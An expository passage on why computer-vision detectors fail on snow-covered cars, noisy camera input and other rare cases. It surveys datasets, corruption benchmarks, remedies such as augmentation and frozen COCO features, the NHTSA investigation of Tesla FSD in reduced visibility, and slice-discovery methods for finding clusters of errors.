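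In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of missing training cases. They simulated German rural roads in summer and under three levels of snow, trained detectors to find the white posts beside the road, and calculated the lane markings from the posts' positions. When trained only on summer images, two common camera detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, both scored 0.58 in summer and 0.00 in snow, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Versions trained on snowy images scored between 0.57 and 0.74 in snow. The summer-trained detectors probably failed because white posts stand out against green fields but not against snow.

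The lidar detectors in the same experiment, which use measured distances instead of colours, did about equally well in snow whether they had trained in summer or in winter. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) even found that lidar detectors did better in heavier snowfall, probably because snow-covered cars reflect more of the laser pulses back.

Gamerdinger and colleagues also tested three programs that detect lane markings directly. On roads completely covered in snow, the scores of two summer-trained programs fell from 0.92 to 0.04, but the third still scored 0.62, apparently because it had learned that these roads always have two lanes of a fixed width. A missing case therefore causes errors only if it removes the cues that the model relies on. The winter training set was three times as large as the summer one, but that can hardly explain such low scores from detectors that worked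 in summer.

### How a rare case drops out of the data

Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a snow-covered car, and that someone picks 10,000 images at random for training. The probability that none of them shows one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

If snow-covered cars appear in one of every 10,000 images, a random training set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. Reducing the chance of having none to 5% takes about 30,000 images, and a training set needs a million images to contain 100 examples on average. A random test set of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none, so the model's test score usually doesn't reflect the problem.

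Real datasets are more likely to miss such cases because their images are not independent. If the 10,000 images are 100 frames from each of 100 videos, and snow-covered cars appear throughout one video in 10,000, the probability that the dataset contains none rises from 37% to 99%.

Where and when a team records matters even more. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reported that three well-known driving datasets, nuScenes, Argoverse and the Waymo Open Dataset, contained no sequences with snow at the time. If snow appeared in one frame in 10,000 and the Waymo dataset's 200,000 frames were a random sample, the chance of finding no snow would be about two in a billion.

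### Snow-covered cars filmed from drones

*Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023) contains 22 videos of cars in northern Sweden, filmed from drones flying at 120 to 250 metres. People drew boxes around 26,313 cars in 8,450 frames. Each pixel covers 11 to 22 centimetres of ground, so a car 4.5 metres long is only about 20 to 40 pixels long.

The annotated frames are much less varied than the 22 videos suggest. They all come from just five of them, as *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

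| Snow on the ground | Videos | Annotated frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 cm | 7 | 2,004 |
| 1 to 2 cm | 4 | 4,003 |
| 5 to 10 cm | 8 | 2,443 |
| 10 to 15 cm | 2 | 0 |

The snow depths are for the ground, so they give only a rough idea of how much snow was on the cars. There are no labels for the deepest snow.

Mokayed and colleagues trained two small, fast detectors, YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s, on 4,844 of the frames and tested them on 2,394 others. They also trained versions with augmentation, which creates extra training images by altering existing ones. They first simulated snow, rain and fog, but that took too much storage and processing time, so they switched to YOLO's built-in colour and rotation changes.

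| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP at overlap 0.5 | mAP averaged over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 54.2% | 33.7% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| YOLOv8s | 65.8% | 22.4% | 45.1% | 29.8% |
| YOLOv5s with augmentation | 70.6% | 48.2% | 56.0% | 24.1% |
| YOLOv8s with augmentation | 77.1% | 34.6% | 50.7% | 24.1% |

YOLOv5s found only a third of the cars without augmentation and just under half with it. Augmentation also made the boxes fit less well, as the drop in the last column shows. Rotation may be the cause. When a program rotates an image and draws a new upright box around the rotated old one, the new box is usually larger than the car.

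When the same paper compares these results with other drone datasets, it swaps the Nordic figures, listing YOLOv5s's recall as 54.2% and its precision as 33.7%. The table above probably has them in the right order, since Li and colleagues also give 34.6% as the recall of the augmented YOLOv8s. The comparison lists recalls of 90.2% and 97.2% for YOLOv5s on two drone datasets without heavy snow. Those datasets also differ in location and camera angle, so snow can't explain the whole gap.

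All these models had trained on snowy images, so their low scores show that snow-covered cars are hard to find even for a detector that has seen snow. Measuring the effect of leaving snow out of the training data would require training a second model on similar footage without snow and testing both models on the same frames. The training frames came from only three videos, so a lack of variety may also have lowered the scores.

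### Newer results on the Nordic videos

Li and colleagues trained a network on the videos using contrastive learning, which needs no labels such as human-drawn boxes. They made two versions of each frame with different colours or blur, and trained the network to compute similar features for the same patch in both versions and different features for other patches. They then combined these features with those of YOLO11n, a small detector already trained on the COCO photographs. They tested the combined model on one video from a place and date that did not appear in training.

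| Training method | Recall | mAP at overlap 0.5 | Standard deviation of mAP over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of YOLO11n retrained on the labelled frames | 45.0% | 46.6% | 2.0 |
| Features from unlabelled snow video only | 40.7% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| Features from COCO, kept fixed | 53.3% | 55.4% | 3.8 |
| Both sets of features, kept fixed | 56.0% | 58.2% | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping the COCO features unchanged. Retraining the whole detector on a few thousand similar frames seems to have overwritten useful general features. The unlabelled snow video added another 2.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Over five different splits of the data, it added 2.2 points on average, though it didn't help in every split.

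On the original split, the combined method raised mAP from 61.3% to 70.2%. Li and colleagues consider their own split, which gives lower scores, more realistic. Both splits train on the same three videos, but the original split's test set includes an additional video with very little snow, which probably explains much of the difference in scores.

DETR, a different type of detector in which every part of the image can influence the interpretation of every other part, did better still. In *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (Mokayed, Saini and colleagues, 2024), it reached a recall of 62.5%. An extra step that picks out stable regions of the image raised this to 70.2%, which still meant missing three cars in ten. Small differences between papers mean little here, because the 2024 paper gives Faster R-CNN an mAP of only 10.15% without enhancements, while the 2023 paper reported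 46.2% for the same type of detector on the same dataset.

### Grading photographs by snow coverage

The Nordic data cannot show how errors increase as more of an object disappears under snow. Ding, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CF-YOLO*, tried to measure this with RSOD, a set of 2,100 photographs of real snowy scenes, mostly of towns and traffic. They defined an object's snow coverage rate as

SCR = area of snow inside the object's box / area of the box.

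A small network detects the snow, because outlining it all by hand would have cost too much. It was trained on images almost entirely covered in snow to output 1 at every pixel. Its units use a function that peaks at 1 and falls off on both sides, so each unit responds to a narrow range of patterns. One of the network's 32 output maps turned out to respond almost only to snow. An object's coverage rate is the share of pixels in its box that are bright in that map, for example 0.75 for a heavily covered object and 0.07 for a nearly clear one. The rate also counts snow on the ground behind the object, so a clean car on a snowy street scores above zero.

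Ding and colleagues used these rates and their own judgement to sort the photographs into four grades, then tested detectors trained only on COCO. The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5.

| Detector | Easy (600 images) | Normal (1,000) | Difficult (400) | Particularly difficult (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 61.3 | 55.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| SSD300 | 44.2 | 46.8 | 29.8 | 37.4 |
| EfficientDet D0 | 28.6 | 34.4 | 27.1 | 41.0 |
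| EfficientDet D1 | 30.1 | 37.6 | 29.5 | 45.5 |

YOLOv5s lost 22 points between the easiest and hardest grades. Ding and colleagues take such losses as proof that their grading is accurate, but both versions of EfficientDet did best on the photographs graded hardest. The hardest grade contains only 100 images, and the scores combine cars with pedestrians, traffic lights and other classes, so the size and mix of objects may affect the scores as much as the snow does.

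Ding and colleagues found that YOLOv5s often missed large objects in snow, although large objects are normally the easiest to detect. When they lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01, boxes appeared around those objects, so the detector had located them but scored them below the usual threshold. A threshold of 0.01 is far too low for practical use, but the result suggests that some of the cues the detector learned still work in snow, and that retraining doesn't have to start from scratch.

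Retraining on the RSOD photographs improved all four detectors in the table. After only 20 passes through the training set, YOLOv5s rose from 55.4 to 64.6 on the 210 test photographs, and the other three gained 13 to 21 points. This is the most direct measurement of how much it helps to add real photographs of the missing case. Only part of the gain came from seeing snow-covered objects, because COCO already contains some snow (its classes include skis and snowboards) and the detectors also learned from the RSOD photographs what kinds of streets to expect in the test.

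### Whether synthetic snow can replace real snow

Snow-covered cars can be photographed only in some places and months, and people then have to label the images by hand. Adding snow by computer to labelled summer images would be much cheaper, because the existing labels would still apply.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, compared synthetic images of bad weather with real ones. They replayed the same scenes in clear and bad weather in a driving simulator, made the results more realistic with an image generator, and trained a network on such pairs to convert real clear photographs into bad-weather images. The simulator had no snow, so the synthetic snow came from the image generator and from simple edits, such as brightening light areas and drawing flakes. They then trained a segmentation model on real clear images plus different kinds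 of extra images. The scores are the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, in per cent.

| Extra training images | Score on real snow | Score on all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.97 | 75.09 |
| Simple edits | 77.79 | 75.86 |
| Full synthetic set | 77.85 | 76.48 |
| Real images of fog, rain, snow and night | 82.54 | 78.27 |

Training on synthetic images improved results on snow by 0.9 points, and training on real images improved them by 5.6. The synthetic images gave about 16% of the gain from real images on snow, compared with 44% across all conditions. The full synthetic set was also barely better on snow than the simple edits. The comparison between real and synthetic images somewhat favours the real ones, because they show new streets and vehicles, while many of the synthetic ones show the same scenes as the clear photographs in different weather.

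Part of the problem may be that synthetic images put too little snow on the cars. Image generators tend to distort objects, so Shapiro and colleagues blended each generated picture with the simulator's original. In one version of their system, the generated picture had a weight of 0.9 on buildings and pavements but only 0.1 on cars, so the cars stayed almost bare. According to Ding and colleagues, many older synthetic datasets consist of clean photographs with falling snow drawn over them, and methods trained on them ignore the snow that lies on objects. Such images may help a detector cope with snowfall without preparing it for buried cars.

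Real images of other bad weather can partly make up for missing images of snow. Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on clear images plus images of one other condition, then tested it on real snow. It scored 44.5 when the added condition was snow, 41.0 with rain, 39.8 with fog and 37.4 with night. Adding all four raised the score to 47.0. The detector trained on all four scored only 32.3 on clear images, because the objects in them were smaller and harder to find. A detector can therefore score higher in snow than in clear weather because the objects in the snow images are larger.

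Studies of other subjects also suggest using synthetic images to supplement real ones. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) found that, for detecting pallets, training on up to 500 synthetic images alone was far less useful than training on 160 real ones. Mixing synthetic images with a tenth of the real data produced the most notable improvement. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) warns that synthetic images can look plausible without adding useful training information.

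### When the car is in the image but has no label

A case can also appear in the images but be missing from the labels. If the person drawing boxes overlooks a snow-covered car, the training program treats that part of the image as background. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) notes that many popular datasets have missing labels, which give the detector a confusing training signal.

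Suppose a detector gives a region a probability p of being a car. With the usual loss function, the penalty is −ln p if the region is labelled with a box and −ln(1 − p) if it is not. For an unlabelled car, the penalty is therefore 2.30 for a correct and confident answer of p = 0.9 but only 0.11 for a wrong answer of p = 0.1, so training pushes the detector towards the wrong answer.

Now suppose that annotators labelled a share q of all snow-covered cars, and that the detector cannot tell the labelled ones from the rest. Its average loss on them is

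−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. If annotators labelled 30% of the cars, the ideal score for every one of them is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector will then miss them all, even though the training set contains correct examples.

How much harm unlabelled cars do depends on how the detector chooses its background examples. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) explains this for two-stage detectors like Faster R-CNN. The first stage searches the whole image for regions that may contain an object, and a random piece of background is unlikely to contain an unlabelled car. The second stage classifies only the promising regions, so unlabelled cars are much more common among its background examples. Some detectors also train on the background regions that are hardest to classify, and unlabelled objects then count as negative examples, as *An Iterative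 Labeling Method for Annotating Fisheries Imagery* (2022) points out. One-stage detectors cope less well with missing labels than two-stage ones, according to *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

One common remedy is to stop treating every unlabelled region as background. *SparseDet* (2022) sets aside regions that the detector identifies as likely objects but that overlap no labelled box, and the fisheries method similarly leaves out regions with high scores. This keeps unlabelled objects from being treated as background only if the detector already recognises them. A snow-covered car with a score of 0.05 would still count as background, so the method fails on the objects the detector recognises least.

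Snow makes missing labels more likely because people overlook the same cars that detectors do. Mokayed and colleagues say that even people struggle to spot snow-covered cars from the air. If their annotators missed some, the detectors learned to ignore similar cars, and the test counted correct detections of the unlabeled cars as false alarms. The section on learning from existing data gives counts of missing labels in driving datasets.

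### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real snow photographs | YOLOv5s on RSOD, mAP at overlap 0.5 | 55.4 | 64.6 | 9.2 |
| Real images of all bad weather | Segmentation of real snow scenes, average overlap | 77.0 | 82.5 | 5.6 |
| Synthetic bad weather | The same | 77.0 | 77.9 | 0.9 |
| Changes of colour and rotation | YOLOv5s on Nordic videos, mAP at overlap 0.5 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 8.7 |
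| Keeping features from COCO fixed | YOLO11n on one Nordic video, mAP at overlap 0.5 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 8.8 |
| Adding unlabelled snow video to these features | The same | 55.4 | 58.2 | 2.8 |

Gains are directly comparable only when they come from the same test. In the one test that compared real with synthetic weather, real images clearly improved results more than synthetic ones. Collecting real images need not take long. Pitropov and colleagues recorded their 7,000 annotated winter frames in three days of driving, but the frames come from 75 short sequences, so they show far fewer than 7,000 distinct situations.

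Augmentation is the easiest remedy, but rotating or recolouring an image of a snow-free car never produces a car buried in snow. Augmentation worked on the Nordic videos because the training frames already contained snow. Features learned from a large, general dataset such as COCO helped as much as augmentation did there, without any new images of snow. They are the more promising remedy for cases nobody has thought of, since they don't depend on knowing in advance what is missing.

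Even very large training sets miss rare cases. Suppose there are 10,000 different rare cases, each appearing in one image in a million, so that together they make up 1% of all images. A random training set of a million images has a 37% chance of missing any given case, so it will miss about 3,700 of them. Those missing cases will appear in about 0.37% of the images the model processes in use. Ten million training images would cover nearly all of the 10,000 cases, but would still miss most cases that occur only once in 100 million images.

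Rarer cases are practically endless because conditions combine. Six kinds of weather, four kinds of light, twenty types of vehicle, eight viewing angles and five degrees of concealment give 19,200 combinations. New vehicles and road layouts also appear after data collection ends.

A team can estimate how often missing cases will appear without knowing what they are. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the share of future images showing an unseen case is roughly the number of cases seen exactly once divided by the number of training images. In the example above, about 3,700 cases appear exactly once in the million training images, so the estimate is 0.37%, which is correct. The estimate assumes that future images come from the same source as the training set, so if a team records only in summer, it won't account for cases that appear only in winter. The model's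 errors in use are a better guide to collecting those cases, and the alarms described later are one way to find the errors.

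## How noisy inputs produce repeated errors

Sensor noise differs in every frame, but the errors it causes are often systematic because random changes to an image tend to push a detector's scores in one direction, usually down.

Suppose the scores a detector gives to cars follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the detector misses about 7% of the cars. If blur lowers the mean to 0.48, the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, and the detector misses about 60%. Someone who knows that the image is blurred can predict that the detector will miss most of the cars, though not which ones.

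A wider spread alone would do less damage. If the mean stayed at 0.62 and the standard deviation doubled to 0.16, the detector would miss 23% of the cars. The wider spread would also raise some boxes, including wrong ones, from their normal scores below 0.5 to above the threshold.

A very simple detector shows why randomness can lower a score so reliably. Suppose it compares a patch of 10,000 pixels with a stored pattern, using

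score = (x · t) / (|x| |t|).

Here x lists the brightness of each pixel in the patch and t lists the pattern, both measured from their average. The product x · t multiplies the lists pixel by pixel and adds up the results, and |x| is the square root of the sum of squares. A patch identical to the pattern scores 1. Adding random noise whose squares add up to the same total as the pattern's lowers the score to about 0.71. The noise barely changes the numerator, because its positive and negative values nearly cancel, but it increases |x| by a factor of about √2, because squares are never negative and so can't cancel. With fresh noise, the score nearly always lands within 0.01 of 0.71. A neural network is far more complicated, but it also adds up thousands of pixel values, so random noise can have a similarly steady effect on it.

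*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes an experiment in which noise left a recognisable pattern in a classifier's failures. The researchers added light random noise to 10% of the training images and half of the test images. They trained an 18-layer classifier, then fitted a simple separator for each class to tell the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. Ranking the test images with these separators picked out the noisy ones more reliably than ranking them by the classifier's confidence. Some of the images ranked hardest were not noisy, so noise was only one source of difficulty.

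### From the scene to the model

An image can lose information at each step between the car and the detector. The table lists the most likely effects, but a particular detector may behave differently.

| Source | Effect on the image | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and snowflakes in the air | Hide small areas and add bright streaks or spots | Misses, some false boxes |
| Fog | Reduces contrast, most of all at a distance | Misses of distant objects |
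| Dirt or water on the lens | Blocks or blurs the same area in every frame | Misses in that area |
| Low light | Removes detail from dark areas | Misses of dark or unlit objects |
| Motion blur | Smears detail along the direction of movement | Misses and badly placed boxes |
| Sensor noise | Adds fine grain | Misses, false alarms on textured surfaces |
| Compression | Removes fine detail and adds false edges | Misses of small objects, some false boxes |
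| Dropped frames | Remove every object at once | Misses, outdated positions |

In uniform fog, the contrast between an object and its background shrinks with distance d in proportion to e^(−βd), where β describes the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps only 5%. A detector may therefore work well on nearby cars but miss nearly everything further away.

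Snow can cover the cars a detector is looking for. Pitropov and colleagues describe how falling snow also hides the surroundings, weakens the signals that reach the sensors, and builds up on the sensors themselves. Snow stuck to the lens stays in one part of the picture while the scene moves behind it, so the detector may lose each passing car at the same place.

Software first has to detect that a lens is blocked. According to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*, the US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's feature for moving a parked car by remote control after the company released six updates to improve its detection of blocked cameras. Further updates reduced the number of blockages that the software failed to detect in wet and snowy conditions.

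In low light, a longer exposure reduces noise in a camera's images but increases motion blur. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. That variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Pitropov and colleagues' cameras exposed each image for 0.8 to 1 millisecond. In one millisecond, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 centimetres, which is less than one pixel at a distance of ten metres. An exposure of 1/30 of a second would collect 33 times as much light as a one-millisecond exposure and make the noise nearly six times smaller relative to the signal, but the car would move 46 centimetres and smear across more than 20 pixels.

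Fine grain can also cause false alarms. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) built a detector for objects that no training set contains, such as lost cargo. It erases patches of the road, fills them in from their surroundings, and uses a neural network to compare the result with the original. Filling in a patch removes any obstacle there, so a large difference suggests an obstacle. To train the network, the researchers pasted people, vehicles and signs onto photographs of empty road. The pasted objects' sharp edges made the network too sensitive to fine detail, and it raised false alarms on road surfaces rougher than those in training. The roughness was real texture rather than noise, but sensor grain has the same kind of rapid change in brightness.

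Dropped frames are easy to overlook because they leave no image to inspect. One of Pitropov and colleagues' driving sequences lacks 15 images from one camera. At ten images per second, that is a gap of 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. The labelled data excludes this sequence. That is reasonable when people have to draw the boxes, but a detector trained and tested on the remaining sequences would never receive input with this fault.

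Averaging several frames also helps with some sources of noise more than others. Sensor noise changes with each frame, so averaging nine frames of a still scene reduces it to a third. Fog, darkness and a dirty lens affect all nine frames in much the same way, so averaging does not remove their effects.

### Measuring robustness with artificial corruptions

Bad weather changes the traffic, the streets and the number of pedestrians as well as the quality of the image. To isolate the effect of image quality, researchers use software to degrade the images in a labelled test set. The labels still apply, and any loss of accuracy must come from the degradation.

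*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test images, including random noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The test covers ordinary degradation, unlike tests that search for the smallest change that will fool a particular model.

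*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the work, defines the corruption error for one type of corruption c as

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels, and A₁ to A₅ are those of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values:

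mCE = (1/15) Σ CE_c.

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. But a model can get a low mCE by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. The relative corruption error corrects for this by subtracting each model's error rate on clean images from its error rate at each corruption level before dividing.

Suppose that a newer classifier has an error rate of 25% on clean images and 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% at the five levels of blur, while AlexNet has 45% on clean images and 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% with blur. Blur raises both models' error rates by the same amount at each level, so the newer model is no more robust to blur, even though its corruption error is only 275/375, or 73%. Relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error rate first. The remaining errors add up to 150 points for both models, so the newer model's relative corruption error is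 100%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real models. Relative robustness hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet, the later family of classifiers that includes the ResNet-50 tested on video.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so a small difference in mCE between papers may come from the preparation. The 2018 version also tells researchers not to train on any of the test's 75 combinations of corruption and severity, because the test is meant to measure how models handle unfamiliar damage.

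In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to detectors. They corrupted two general photograph collections and one of street scenes to create Pascal-C, Coco-C and Cityscapes-C. Standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original performance, so a detector with an mAP of 40 on clean images would fall to between 12 and 24. A drop in mAP doesn't separate missed objects from false boxes, so a team that wants to predict errors in fog has to look at recall in fog.

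These scores are for detectors from 2019 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Newer evidence comes from different tests, but bad weather and darkness still reduce accuracy. In 2025, Shapiro and colleagues' segmentation model did worse in such conditions when it had trained only on clear images. *What's the Catch?* found that vision-language models can pick out a frame of pure noise, but that is much easier than finding a car in a partly degraded picture, so the result is weak evidence of their accuracy in rain.

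Tests that use artificial corruptions also omit some of the problems real cameras have. ImageNet-C degrades single photographs with one corruption at a time and doesn't include dropped video frames. A camera on a wet road at night may have water on the lens, glare from headlights and a noisy sensor all at once. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore evidence that a model is robust to the corruptions in the test, but weaker evidence that it is robust to the input from a particular camera.

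### Training on degraded images

The most direct remedy is to degrade some of the training images the way the camera is likely to. The labels remain correct, and the detector learns which cues remain useful in degraded images. For example, it may learn to rely less on paint texture and more on the car's outline.

Michaelis and colleagues encouraged this indirectly by stylising the training images, which means redrawing each photograph with another picture's textures while keeping its shapes. Stylising made detectors substantially more robust across corruption types, severity levels and datasets, even though none of the test corruptions looks like a painting. Lis and colleagues used a more specific method to address false alarms on rough roads. They blurred the training images to soften the pasted edges, then added noise at two scales to imitate a more varied road surface.

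Training a network on one kind of image damage doesn't necessarily help it with another, because the two may need different responses. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces independent noise to a third, but it further weakens the detail in a blurred image. A network that learns to smooth its input to cope with noise may therefore do no better on blurred images, or do worse.

Two experiments described earlier show that training on one kind of input can have limited benefits for another. Training on images with noise, blur or compression did little to make Shankar and colleagues' classifiers more stable on video. Shapiro and colleagues' detector handled snow less well after training on images of fog or night than after training on images of snow.

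Robustness to one kind of disturbance can also carry over to another unintentionally. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a defence against deliberate attacks, which attackers had already bypassed, still made a classifier substantially more robust to ordinary disturbances. Because it is hard to predict when robustness will carry over, a team has to test each kind of damage it expects in use, including kinds it left out of training.

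### Restoring the image first

A second remedy is to clean up the image before it reaches the detector and leave the detector unchanged. Restoration software may remove haze, sharpen blurred areas or smooth out noise. Lis and colleagues used a simple form of this preprocessing when they blurred the camera images in both training and testing.

Restoration helps when the information is still in the image but in an unfamiliar form. In fog, each pixel is a mixture:

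I = tJ + (1 − t)A,

where J is the brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. Software that can estimate A and t can solve for J:

J = (I − (1 − t)A) / t.

Suppose a car differs from the road by 60 brightness levels in clear air, t is 0.05, and the camera adds noise of about 2 levels. In the foggy image, the difference is only 3 levels. Dividing by 0.05 restores it to 60 but also raises the noise from 2 levels to 40. The difference is 1.5 times the noise both before and after. The restored contrast may suit a detector trained in clear weather, but the division adds no evidence that a car is there.

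Restoration programs based on neural networks can go further and fill in missing detail from what they learned in training. This makes the picture look better, but the added detail may be wrong. The program may draw a plausible empty road where a snowflake hid a pedestrian, or sharpen a shadow into something like a car. A clearer picture is therefore poor evidence that restoration helps the detector. A better test is to compare the detector's recall and precision on the same degraded images with and without restoration.

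Wipers, headlights and better exposure settings avoid this problem by preventing the damage before the image is recorded, while the information is still available.

### Refusing to answer

If noise has destroyed the information a model needs, the best response is to report that the input is unusable. In the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition, programs had to classify short heart recordings from a hand-held device as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), another rhythm, or "too noisy".

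Whether to refuse depends on the costs. If an answer has a probability p of being right, a wrong answer costs W and a refusal costs R, then answering costs (1 − p)W on average. Refusing is cheaper when

1 − p > R / W.

For a heart recording, R, the penalty for refusing to answer, may be only the inconvenience of recording again. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the program should refuse whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%.

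The challenge's final score didn't reward refusal directly. It averaged the results for the three rhythm classes and left out the noisy class, so a program gained from refusing mainly by avoiding a wrong rhythm. The boundary of the noisy class was also uncertain. In the first set of labels, 46 of the 8,528 training recordings counted as too noisy. After the organisers had the labels revised, the number was 279. A program can learn to refuse only as consistently as people label the examples. (The same recordings return later with a check on heart rhythm.)

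A detector has no natural way to indicate that an image is unreadable. When fog hides every car, it returns no boxes, just as it does for an empty road. The software that plans the vehicle's path therefore needs a separate signal that the camera's view is obscured. The detector's confidence is a doubtful basis for that signal, because a missed car has no box and so no confidence score. Even for a classifier, which always gives an answer, confidence was the less reliable guide to noisy images in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*.

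Software in a moving car also has to refuse early enough for the driver to take over. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to do so travels 139 metres first. If fog hides cars until they are 100 metres away, a warning issued only when the detector loses the car ahead comes too late, so the software has to respond to the fog itself. But a sensitive alarm that checks the image once a second and is wrong once in a thousand checks produces 3.6 false warnings an hour, and drivers may learn to ignore them.

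### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating an alarm of this kind since 17 October 2024. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision, relies only on cameras to detect the road and traffic. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when poor visibility degrades the cameras' performance. The first stage of the investigation followed four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes one in which a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian.

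NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time it ended that stage on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, an update it began developing in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

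These findings from individual crashes support a concern that the alarm fails in glare and in airborne dust or fog. They don't show how often it fails, because NHTSA selected cases that had ended in a collision. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the vehicles have a safety defect.

That is the purpose of the second stage, an engineering analysis that NHTSA opened on the same day. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage. NHTSA is examining which vehicles have the updated software, how well the software recognises poor visibility, and whether it warns drivers in time. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

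In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust, where Tesla set the alarm's threshold, and how often the alarm was right and wrong. It also asked whether changes made to reduce false braking had caused the software to miss more real cases, and about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA limited the inquiry to conditions that the vehicle can't clear for itself, noting that wipers and headlights can deal with some rain and darkness.

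The letter also requests tests of a "direct photon-counting" method, which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as ongoing.

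## Working out which cause is at work

When a detector misses a car, the miss alone doesn't show whether the cause is domain shift, a missing training case or a noisy input. The remedy may be labelled frames from the camera for domain shift, images of snow-covered cars for a missing case, or a heated lens for a noisy input. A team that picks the wrong remedy may pay for thousands of labels and see little improvement.

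A team can use software for much of the search for cars that the detector misses unusually often. To find out why it misses them, the team needs to run experiments, which it can do by changing one circumstance at a time.

### Finding groups of errors automatically

Slice discovery methods search for patterns in a model's errors without a list of properties prepared in advance. They usually work in five steps:

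1. The software runs the model on labelled images and marks the wrong answers.
2. A neural network converts each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar vectors.
3. A clustering program groups images whose vectors lie close together and picks out groups with many errors.
4. A person or another program describes what the images in each group have in common.
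5. The team collects fresh images that fit the description and measures whether the error rate on them is really higher.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated the first four steps. For photographs, their method, also named Domino, takes its vectors from CLIP, which converts images and phrases into vectors that can be compared with each other. Domino groups all the images, including those the model got right, by maximising

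Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

Here zᵢ is the vector of image i, yᵢ is its true class and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. P(j) is the share of images in group j, and the other terms are the probabilities of finding that vector, class and answer in the group. A high γ favours groups that contain a single type of error, such as missed cars, while a low γ favours groups of images that look alike.

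To describe a group, Domino averages the group's vectors and subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder. For a group of cars, the subtraction removes what cars have in common and leaves what is unusual about the cars in that group. In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, Domino found that a standard classifier had trouble with race cars and photographs taken inside cars.

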